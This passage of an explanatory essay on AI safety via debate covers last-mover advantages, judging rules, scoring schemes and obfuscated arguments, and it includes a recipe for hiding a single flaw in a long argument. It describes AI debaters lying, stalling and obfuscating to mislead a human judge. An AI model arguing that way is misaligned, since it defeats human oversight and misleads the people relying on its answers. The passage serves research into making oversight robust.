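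| Switches revealed to be on | Judge's belief that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| One | 98% |
| Two | 1% |

If Alice wants a high number and speaks last, the judge's belief ends at 98%. She says something irrelevant if Bob has revealed a switch, and reveals a switch if he has said something irrelevant. If Bob wants a low number and speaks last, the best Alice can do is 2.9%, by saying something irrelevant. If she reveals a switch instead, he reveals another and the belief drops to 1%. In both cases the judge is very confident and agrees with whoever spoke last.

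Kovařík and Carey prove that when the speaking order is random, the best answers are exactly those between these two extremes, here 0.029 and 0.98. If the debaters choose different answers in this range, the one who speaks second gains the whole difference between the two answers. The worst error that optimal debaters can produce is at least half the width of the range. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend testing a debate by reversing the speaking order, because if the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

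Giving each debater two statements would not help with the lamp, because the last speaker would still decide the outcome. Three each would help, because either debater could then reveal all the switches alone. In general, when each debater makes *N* statements, honest answers win if the question depends on at most *N* features, but the error can be as large as possible if it depends on even one more.

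The order test can miss such errors. Suppose the question is whether ten lottery tickets are all winners, and they are. Alice can make only nine statements, so she shows nine winning tickets, while Bob says nothing relevant. Winning tickets are rare, so the judge assumes the tenth is a loser and gets the answer wrong. The judge makes the same mistake when the debaters speak in the reverse order. So a small difference between the two orders doesn't show that the debate is working, although a large one is a bad sign.

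Their third kind of hard question lets the liar stall. The liar reveals an unlikely problem, and the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero until the honest debater reveals an equally unlikely fix. A question can contain many pairs of problems and fixes, or problems that take several statements to explain away. The liar then keeps raising problems until time runs out, as Bob did with his two objections to Bali.

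### Evidence that adds up

Speaking last gives a debater no advantage when each fact is independent evidence. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater should therefore reveal its strongest facts, and the order of the facts doesn't change the judge's final odds.

Suppose the odds of "yes" to "no" start at 1:1. Alice has three facts for "yes", which multiply the odds of "yes" by 8, 2 and 2. Bob has three facts for "no", each of which multiplies the odds of "no" by 4. The full evidence gives odds of 32:64, so the correct probability of "yes" is one third.

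| Statements each | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's belief in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 3 | 32 | 64 | 33% |

A short debate can still give the wrong answer here, because it favours the side with one striking fact over the side with several good ones. The error shrinks as the weaker facts come out. If the debaters present their facts from strongest to weakest, the judge can also bound the error, because no later fact can be stronger than the last one the same debater revealed. The judge can stop once the remaining statements could no longer change the winner.

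Kovařík and Carey also consider statements that each reveal only one binary digit of one feature, such as which half of its range the value lies in. They assume that each feature matters half as much to the answer as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1 across all possible worlds, their proof shows that after 1 + 2 + … + *n* statements each, the judge's belief is within (n + 2)/2<sup>n+1</sup> of the truth. This bound is 0.11 after 15 statements each and about 0.006 after 55. The first speaker can guarantee it alone by revealing the important digits, so the last speaker can't gain much.

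The last word matters in the lamp and stalling examples because one statement changes what another means. Rebuttals do the same, so a debate in which nothing could depend on the last word would have no rebuttals and would be less useful for exposing a subtle lie.

These debates also lack the kind of claim that made the prime debate work. Alice can't say "all ten tickets are winners" and challenge Bob to find one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey think debate probably can't succeed without broad claims that a debater stays committed to, so their negative results apply most directly to debates that consist only of raw facts.

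### Which replies should count

Economists have studied similar problems in which the judge thinks harder about why a debater chose a particular fact. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a question with five aspects, each supporting either Alice or Bob. The debater supported by at least three should win. The debaters know all five aspects, but the judge can hear only two arguments in total. Debaters can't lie, and they can raise only aspects that support them.

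There are 32 possible cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that produce the fewest wrong verdicts. If Alice opens and any reply from Bob wins, she can win only when all five aspects support her. The judge is then wrong in all 15 cases in which she has three or four. Ignoring Bob's reply is equally bad, because Alice then wins the 15 cases in which she has only one or two. Much better rules exist:

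| Format | Rule | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob replies to Alice | Any reply wins | 15 |
| Only Alice speaks | Any two arguments win | 10 |
| Both speak at once | Best possible | 5 |
| Only Alice speaks | Best possible | 4 |
| Bob replies to Alice | Best possible | 3 |

(The figure for simultaneous arguments adds up probabilities, since debaters may choose at random.)

When only Alice speaks, the best rule requires her to argue either two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. She can always do this if she has three aspects, so the judge errs only when she has exactly two and they form one of the four accepted pairs. When Bob replies, the best rule accepts only certain replies to each argument.

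| Alice raises | Bob wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If only aspects 1 and 2 support Alice, she wrongly wins by raising 1, because Bob can't answer with 2. She also wrongly wins if only 3 and 4 support her. If only 1, 3 and 5 support her, she should win, but Bob can answer any of them with 2 or 4, so she loses. The judge decides the other 29 cases correctly.

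Under this rule, Alice wins if she raises 1 and Bob replies with 3, and she also wins if she raises 3 and he replies with 1. Neither argument defeats the other, even though all five aspects carry equal weight. This happens because the judge also learns from Bob's choice of reply. If he answers 1 with 3, he is in effect admitting that he doesn't have 2. Glazer and Rubinstein show that every optimal rule in their model has this property.

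They found hints that people reason in a similar way. One question described a debate in which an opponent shows that one television channel was better on Tuesday, and the reply has time to show that the other channel was better on either Wednesday or Thursday, but not both. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was the stronger reply. Skipping Wednesday might suggest that that day's report was unfavourable.

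A judge using the best rule would need to consult a table, which is hard to imagine in a debate about anything complicated. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that someone could explain in a sentence. In their example, the aspects are whether education has improved in each of five capital cities, grouped into two in the Far East and three elsewhere. A reply must come from the same group as the argument it answers. This rule gives seven wrong verdicts, compared with four when one person gives two arguments from a single group. The advantage of hearing a reply therefore depends on the judge knowing which replies to accept.

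The judge can reach the right verdict in all 32 cases if Alice makes a different kind of claim. She names three aspects that she says support her, and Bob wins only if he proves that one of them doesn't. If three aspects do support her, he can't do this. If fewer do, any three she names must include at least one that supports Bob. Bob has the last word, and the judge checks at most one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this kind of claim only to explain that they exclude it because they are interested in arguments and counterarguments, but it is much closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind.

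### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study how little speakers need to be able to prove for a decision maker to reach the right conclusion. Several informed speakers address the decision maker in turn, each trying to influence the decision. Their *Partial Provability in Communication Games* gives trials, lobbying and political debates as examples. Lipman and Seppi look for rules that work even if the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' motives or strategies.

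If the speakers have conflicting interests, surprisingly little proof is enough. Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the result as an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless somebody refutes that party's claim. For this to work, the speaker must expect a severe penalty for a refuted claim, and the opponent must want to refute it.

For example, suppose Alice has to say how many weeks a passport will take, from one to ten. Bob can't prove which number is right, but he can refute any wrong one. If the answer is six and Alice says "two", Bob refutes her and she loses. If she says "six", he can't refute her. The judge learns the exact number even though nobody could have proved it directly.

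Under this rule, Bob, the critic, speaks last, and Alice, the claimant, wins if he fails to refute her claim. This removes the last-mover advantage only because every refutation in these models is valid. Human judges can accept an invalid one. If Bob can invent a convincing objection to any true claim, he wins every debate under this rule. A judge who demands too much proof makes the opposite mistake and believes Alice's lie because Bob's valid objection was too hard to follow.

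## How to judge a final statement that nobody can answer

If a judge might accept an invalid refutation, debaters need a chance to answer it, and then a chance to respond to that answer. Eventually the debate stops, and the judge has to evaluate a final statement that nobody had a chance to answer.

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski asked other researchers on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, about this problem. Demski considered a policy from high-school debating, in which a statement counts as true if nobody opposes it and as false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody then refutes the refutation. Demski rejected this policy because it rewards whoever gets the last word. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, a judge who followed it would change sides with every new statement.

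The problem extends to earlier turns if the debaters know when the debate will end. If Bob speaks last, he can say something indefensible because Alice has no turn left to criticise it. One turn earlier, Alice can make any claim that Bob would need more than one statement to expose. On the turn before that, Bob can get away with any claim that would take even longer to expose. The centipede game unravels in the same way.

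The judge could instead ignore debating conventions and favour whichever answer seems more likely. In Demski's counterexample, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time hears a debate about the sum of a long list. Bob says the total is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. Alice says 92 and refuses to explain. The judge can't check either total. If Alice chose her answer first, the judge may even lean towards her, since she could have taken the true answer and left Bob to defend a false one. Explaining her total would only give Bob something to attack, so the halving that worked for the primes never starts.

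Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater to say something recognisably false loses. Alice can defeat this rule too by staying silent, because the judge has fewer chances to recognise a false statement when she says less.

### Trusting a claim as far as an opponent could have challenged it

Christiano replied to Demski with a rule that depends on the depth limit, the number of further rounds in which a debater can still challenge a claim:

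- With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- With *N* + 1 rounds left and no challenges, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds.

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues had reached by the end of 2019, challenging a statement starts a new debate about the disputed point with one fewer round, and whoever wins that new debate wins the whole debate.

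The prime-counting debate shows how the judge's trust can build backward from the last step. The judge can check a single number without help. With one round left, Bob could expose a false claim about two numbers, so if he doesn't challenge such a claim, the judge can believe it. Each extra round lets the debaters halve the range once more, so the judge can believe an unchallenged claim about twice as many numbers.

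| Rounds left | Most numbers an unchallenged count can cover and still deserve belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 |

Christiano says that a judge who hears "X because Y & Z" with no rounds left should accept it only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. This rule stops the unravelling at its first step. If Alice ends the debate by announcing that there are 9 primes up to 20, she gains nothing, because the claim isn't evident to the judge and nobody can challenge it. Announcing the same total one round earlier doesn't help her either, since one round can settle a claim about only two numbers. Under this rule, it helps if everyone knows when the debate will end, because the judge needs the number of remaining rounds to work out how strongly an opponent's silence supports a claim.

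The rule also gives Alice a reason to explain her total of 92. According to Christiano, a debater in the experiments at OpenAI usually won if their arguments were simple enough to support fully in the available rounds and the opponent's arguments left the opposite claim looking just as reasonable.

When a debate ended early because the debaters conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded and that no other claim was open to an obvious one. They also had both debaters write their arguments simultaneously, then their objections simultaneously, partly because they worried about first- and last-mover advantages. Neither debater speaks last under these rules, but both sides' objections still go unanswered when the depth limit reaches zero. The judge therefore needs something like Christiano's rule even when the order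 favors neither side.

### Where the rule gives no clear verdict

Two conflicting answers can both survive the remaining rounds. With two rounds left, "8 primes up to 20" and "9 primes up to 20" are equally safe, since two halvings can leave five numbers in dispute. Christiano expects the judge to more or less ignore statements like these. He calls what a judge can infer when two different answers could each survive *N* more rounds "basically the open research question". The hope is that the inference gets stronger as *N* grows.

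If the judge is wrong about a final statement, the mistake also carries up to the earlier ones, as it did for the judge who thought 9 was prime. Adding rounds doesn't correct it, because the induction starts from whatever the judge believes at depth zero.

Early in training, silence is weak evidence that an argument is sound, because debaters overlook flaws they could have pointed out. Christiano accepts this and adds that even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging the argument. If an argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate, nobody will challenge it and the judge will trust it too much.

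Demski also worried about arguments that never reach the bottom. A liar could argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose, or support each false claim with another. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski's second post on the subject, gives an example in which one debater says that 2 + 2 is 4. The other says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If someone challenges 2 + 3 = 6, the liar can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each claim follows from the next, although every sum is too high by one.

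Nobody would fall for this with small numbers, but the same structure could work on a subject the judge doesn't know. Christiano answers that the judge should be very unsure of the last link in the chain and carry that uncertainty back to the first claim, so that a long chain of plausible steps leaves the judge about as doubtful as its final, unsupported statement does. This seems right as a standard, although it is hard for a judge to apply after hearing many convincing steps in a row.

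The liar can also use an endless chain to keep the debate away from the honest argument, which does end. In the discussion under the second post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah preferred rules that make each side attack the other's claims. Demski pointed out that OpenAI's rules don't guarantee this, because the debate may follow either an objection to the liar's chain or an objection to the honest argument. Shah replied that it could follow both, with twice the work.

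In the first discussion, Vanessa Kosoy also suggested avoiding some of these problems by asking yes-or-no questions, assigning one debater to each side and letting the judge give an honest opinion. Because the sides are assigned, the judge can't favour the first debater for having had first choice of answer. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the difficulty with honest judging. The debaters may still fail to expose false claims convincingly in the time they have.

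### Ending the debate at random

Demski's own suggestion for the unravelling problem was to hide when the debate will end. After every statement, the debate stops with the same fixed probability *p*. Debaters then can't save an indefensible claim for a final turn when nobody can answer it, and every statement faces the same expected amount of further criticism.

We can test this in the worst case, where every statement has a convincing reply and the judge sides with whoever spoke last. Let *w* be the chance that Alice wins when she speaks first. If the debate stops after her statement, she wins. Otherwise Bob replies and is in the position she was in, so he wins with probability *w* and she wins with probability 1 − *w*:

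w = p + (1 − p)(1 − w), which gives w = 1/(2 − p)

Alice wins 52.6% of the time if the debate has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each statement, and 67% of the time if the chance is one in two, whether or not she is telling the truth. The random ending replaces a certain win for the last speaker with an advantage for the first. Making the debate longer on average only moves Alice's chance of winning closer to 50%.

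The outlook is better if the liar cannot answer some true statements. Suppose the honest debater can always answer a lie, while the liar finds a convincing reply to only a certain share of honest statements. A debater with no reply loses. The table compares two kinds of debate. One stops with probability 0.1 after each statement, so it would last ten statements on average if nobody ran out of replies. The other has a limit of ten statements. In both, a coin toss decides who starts.

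| Share of honest statements the liar can answer | Honest side wins, random ending | Honest side wins, fixed limit of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 67% | 70% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The random ending never does better here, because it sometimes cuts the honest debater off before they can answer a lie. The debaters in this model can't save a good lie for the final turn, which is the kind of planning Demski wanted to prevent. If they could, the fixed limit would do worse than it does in the table. But tossing a coin for the speaking order already stops the liar from always getting the last word.

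Christiano answered that debate "really doesn't seem to work" with a random ending. The depth rule suggests that this is partly because the judge would no longer know how many rounds an opponent had left to challenge a claim. The judge should believe a claim about sixteen numbers if four rounds are certain to remain, but should trust it much less if the debate might stop after one.

### Scoring each refutation separately

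In the second post, Demski kept the random ending but changed the reward. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning a statement that makes the judge reject the one before it. A defeater can also be a bad argument, and then it has a defeater too.

A commenter objected that this requires somebody to be able to describe the flaw in a simple form and the judge to see that the description fits the argument. The judge might not see that it fits, even if somebody can describe the flaw simply.

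Demski's judge is easy to mislead but willing to be corrected. In one illustration, an AI system proposes a short route through a list of cities, and the judge, without checking the route's length, approves any route the system calls "peaceful" or "democratic". If another debater explains the mistake, the judge corrects it. Debates with this judge need extra rounds to repair its errors, and Demski suspects that these repairs may use up the extra power that the PSPACE theorem gives longer debates.

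The game works as follows:

1. One debater makes a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns replying, until the debate stops at random or nobody has more to say.
3. After each reply, the judge evaluates it as if nobody will defeat it.
4. A reply that seems to defeat the previous statement earns 1 point, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. Conceding earns nothing and costs nothing.

In Demski's example, two debaters advise a user on what to do with a $100 bill. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The judge is convinced again, and the second debater concedes. Both finish on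 −1, which couldn't happen in a zero-sum game.

Demski gave up the zero-sum reward because of how it treats a debater who has run out of honest replies. In an ordinary debate, conceding means certain defeat, so the debater may as well lie and hope that time runs out. Under Demski's scoring, points already lost stay lost, and the question at each turn is whether one more reply is worth making. If the opponent is sure to refute a dishonest reply whenever the debate continues, that reply earns on average

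1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above one half. With *p* = 0.1, lying loses 0.8 points on average and conceding loses nothing, so the debater should concede. If the penalty were 1, which would make the scoring zero-sum, the same lie would gain 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average. That is always positive, because there is some chance that the debate will stop before the refutation.

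With *p* = 0.1, any penalty above 1.11 would deter a lie that the opponent is certain to refute. A penalty of 2 can still deter lies when the opponent misses some of them. If a debater considers only the next statement, a reply is worth making when its chance of being defeated is below 1/(2 × 0.9), or 56%. A liar who expects a higher chance of defeat should concede.

The same threshold applies to honest replies. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has a true refutation, but he thinks there is a 70% chance that she will find a convincing dishonest answer. Replying would earn him 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.7, or −0.26 points on average, so he concedes and the lie stands. In a zero-sum debate he would have replied, because conceding would have lost him the debate anyway. A smaller penalty would make Bob more willing to reply, since a penalty of 1.2 raises the threshold to 93%, but it would deter fewer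 lies. The scoring separates truth from lies only if opponents defeat lies more often than honest statements and the threshold falls between the two rates.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an earlier warning from Kovařík about this kind of incentive. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but stay quiet if confusion makes both sides lose. Demski agreed that the concern applies to the new scoring whenever the debaters aren't already honest.

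A commenter worried that debaters might collude. Demski thought this over-anthropomorphised the training process. If training rewards each statement only for the judge's reaction to it and to the next one, a debater gains nothing from sparing an opponent in the hope of a later favour. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about deals that build up over a long debate, but it doesn't address the example above, where Bob stays silent to avoid losing points.

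The scoring in Demski's game also lets both debaters be honest, so researchers could add a separate penalty for lying if they had a tool that could detect deception inside a model. In a zero-sum debate over different answers, such a penalty could stop the training from working, because one side usually has to defend the worse answer. But honest debaters in Demski's game concede almost immediately, so training gives them little practice at exposing lies in later rounds.

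### When arguments run out, and when they don't

Shah thought that the ordinary zero-sum reward already did what Demski wanted, as long as every chain of convincing replies was shorter than the debate. In that case, the honest debater will reach a statement that the liar can't answer convincingly. That statement is effectively the last word, even if the liar still has ten turns left. As Demski feared, a losing debater may keep lying in the hope that the debate will end before its lies are answered, but this doesn't make lying a winning strategy.

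The condition has to hold for debates of a practical length. One commenter imagined a debate in which each speech has to be twice as long as the one before it to explain what was wrong with it. If the first speech takes ten minutes, four speeches take two and a half hours and eight take more than forty. The honest side might have an unanswerable ninth speech that no judge would hear. Shah accepted that finite debates are harder to analyse, and that it is "presumably not true" that every question can be settled within a fixed number of rounds.

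The other extreme is a debate in which every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing rebuttal. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could then make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters learn about the game through these reactions, and the judge treats honest and dishonest statements alike, accepting each until the other side replies. So if honest play is an equilibrium, there should be an equivalent equilibrium in which debaters at least sometimes lie.

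Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would keep replying until time ran out, with the winner determined by who spoke last. The first outcome is easy to reproduce under Demski's scoring with *p* = 0.1. If Alice always answers a refutation, Bob does best to concede at once, and if Bob never refutes anything, Alice loses nothing by always being ready to answer. Alice's strategy works equally well if her proposal is a lie.

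Demski conceded most of this. When Shah pointed out that a debater might concede to a lie, Demski replied "You're right, that's really bad", and later edited the post to say that it contained little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. That scoring was meant to stop a liar from arguing forever, but if a liar can argue forever, the judge has no way to tell honest from dishonest play. If a liar can't, Shah's argument for ordinary zero-sum scoring applies.

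Demski also accepted that honesty can be an equilibrium in a zero-sum debate, where the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes. But the equilibrium may be weak, because if lying leads to an exchange that either side is equally likely to win, the second debater does no worse by lying than by being honest. Lying may even do better against an opponent who sometimes fails to find the refutation. Shah agreed that the equilibrium gets weaker as more honest claims have dishonest defeaters.

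Shah gave up a different claim, that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied that every correct answer has a decomposition, a tree of sub-claims that a human can check step by step. Being able to expose bad arguments doesn't guarantee that a good argument exists for every truth. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. If it was fish and no evidence of it survives, "fish" is correct, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce this answer, and that the best possible result would be the answer that nobody can know.

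By the end, both thought the case for honesty would have to depend on how hard lies are to find. Demski cautiously guessed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, but dishonest replies might be much harder to find than honest ones. A debater that had become good at honest argument might then stay honest during training, because its first clumsy attempts at lying would fail. This did little to reassure Demski, who wrote that it would be difficult to gain confidence in the assumptions behind it.

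One of Demski's suggestions was to build trust in stages. Training would first aim for statements that an opponent can refute in a single step if they are false, such as a proposed route through a list of cities, where the opponent can point to one wrong leg. Once the debaters did this reliably, researchers would freeze that version and let the judge consult it while training the next. The judge could then check more complicated claims, and the process could repeat. This resembles Christiano's induction over the depth limit, except that the judge would have to wait until the debaters had learned one level before trusting the next.

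Demski had no training procedure that was sure to produce honesty, even at the first stage. The problem remained open in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, listed guarantees about exploration during training among the things debate still needs.

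## Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime debate, Bob can pick the half with the wrong total only because he knows the true totals. Backward induction requires this kind of knowledge at every turn. A debater with limited computing power may know that the current position is winnable without knowing which move wins it.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computation available, even if both know that the conclusion is false.

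Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate between two limited debaters. In a version about primes, both debaters can count exactly in short intervals but only estimate in long ones. They know the exact total for one very long interval, perhaps from a published table, and Alice claims 8 more than that. To split her claim between the two halves of the interval, she estimates the number of primes in each, works out how far the two estimates together fall short of her claim, and adds half of the shortfall to each. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to pick a half at random.

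Suppose it takes 20 halvings to reach an interval short enough to count. There are about a million such intervals, and at most 8 of them contain one of Alice's extra primes. Bob chooses a half at random each time, so his chance of ending up at a false count is at most about 1 in 131,000. Otherwise, Alice's final statement is true, the judge correctly accepts it, and her false total wins. Neither the judge nor the speaking order causes this failure. Adding rounds makes it worse, because each extra halving also halves Bob's chance.

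### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate by having people who understood a physics problem argue about it in front of judges who didn't. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The researchers wanted questions that debaters reliably got right and attentive judges often got wrong. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation for what a slinky does, even though videos clearly showed it.

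At first, debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. When better judges also failed, the team set a target: judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The researchers became convinced that free-text debates wouldn't reach this target. Debaters dodged questions and kept repeating their most persuasive point instead of narrowing down the disagreement. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down misleadingly and then make only true claims about the pieces.

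The team therefore moved to the structured rules, under which each challenge starts a new, narrower debate. In each round, both debaters had 250 characters for two to four supporting claims, and cross-examination dealt with ambiguous wording. By the end of 2020, debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose which point to pursue. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was would regain those points by reaching it, while a liar attacking a sound argument would keep losing points without finding a flaw.

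The researchers also looked for judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Candidates had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the rules and offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour. If the rules held up, Barnes planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

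Being able to choose the next point only helps a debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes had already found a case where the honest side didn't know, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but the researchers didn't want verdicts to depend on weighing two large arguments against each other, because they doubted this would work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

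In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying, and that they had no fix. They published three examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each written as a tree of sub-claims. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to check every claim in the tree.

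The evidence for this is thinner than later accounts suggest. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could get good at producing them with practice. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and suggests that debaters in some settings will tend towards it. The Bernoulli debate supports the first claim, but the second is still a guess.

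### Why picking the false half can mean factoring a number

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, and the debate question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

Bob says the number has factors other than 1 and itself, and he can show this without finding one. If *N* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2<sup>N−1</sup> by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For *N* = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run tests like this on numbers with hundreds of digits. Bob runs one and proves that the test is reliable.

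Alice says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. She picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below *X*.
2. There is no prime factor above *X*.

Bob knows that at least one of these is false. If the claims are taken literally, his first choice is easy, because one of the two secret primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. He gets stuck when the dispute is about only one of the primes. So suppose Alice claims only that the number has no factor up to its square root, which is enough to make it prime. She chooses *X* so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be on either side.

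The square root of RSA-2048 is roughly 2<sup>1024</sup>. If Bob could always tell which half contained the factor, he could attack that half, wait for Alice to split it, and attack the correct half again. After about 1,024 correct choices, only the factor would be left. A reliable method for choosing the false half would therefore factor RSA-2048, and Bob has no method that can do that.

According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an engineer factored a 270-digit number, less than half the length of RSA-2048, in September 2026. Factoring may not stay this hard. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have announced that their researchers found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring became easy, the example would need a different search problem, but the reasoning would be the same.

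### A recipe for hiding one flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for defending an answer that may be false:

1. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it says enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
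4. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and keep going.

The method is easiest to follow in formal logic, where "P ⇒ Q" means "P implies Q" and is false only if P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. Alice claims both A and A ⇒ F. Her first claim is false if A is false, and her second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, but Bob doesn't know which.

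Alice then defends A with a new 50% statement, B. She claims both B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She defends A ⇒ F in the same way with another 50% statement, C. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false.

| What happens to be true | Alice's only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

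Each case has a probability of one in four if A, B and C are unrelated. Every further round of splitting doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so examining her reasoning wouldn't help Bob.

If Bob can't do better than random checks, he needs to check almost everything:

| Rounds of splitting | Claims | Chance that one random check finds the flaw | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
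|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 922 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in a million | About 940,000 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 1 in a billion | About 970 million |

Random checks work much better when an argument can fail only if it has many flaws. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do, when fewer than half do. She must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she lists as support, so ten random checks have about a 94% chance of finding one. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

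Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted when an argument is small enough that debaters can search it for a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

### What limited debaters can still establish

This is why Barnes and Christiano would trust polynomial-time debaters only on questions in MA, where a single written proof is enough. The letters stand for Merlin, who writes the proof, and Arthur, who checks it. Some proof will convince Arthur with high probability if the claim is true, and no proof is likely to convince him if it is false.

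The earlier theorems were stronger because they let a short debate replace an argument far too long to write down, as a hundred halvings did for 2<sup>100</sup> lines about single numbers. The short debate is trustworthy only if Bob would have found a false line anywhere in the long argument. If he can't be relied on to do that, debate is safe only for arguments that the debaters have enough computation to go through in full.

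But if they can do that, they hardly need a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. A commenter on their post suggested a similar scheme in which each debater writes a full argument in advance and the opponent quotes unsupported passages from it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debate in practice, but doesn't get beyond MA.

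The limit is only on size, since MA still covers arguments that no person could read unaided. Barnes and Christiano worry about this limit because experts are justified in believing many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable amount of time. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a sense of which approaches tend to work.

Trained models have the same difficulty. In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagined a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to report how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. A model that learns efficiently won't have kept those records, so its answers would be guesses even though the rule is good.

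### The same objection against an honest argument

The judge could try to solve the problem by letting Bob say, "There is a mistake in there somewhere, but I can't find it." But if the judge accepts this, Alice can say the same about any long, correct argument that Bob makes. If the judge doesn't accept it, Alice wins with her obfuscated arguments.

Checking a small fraction of the steps barely helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flaw. The judge checks 100 random steps and finds no flaw. Even if the argument had a flaw, these checks would miss it 90% of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%. Raising it to 91% would take 922 checks that find no flaw.

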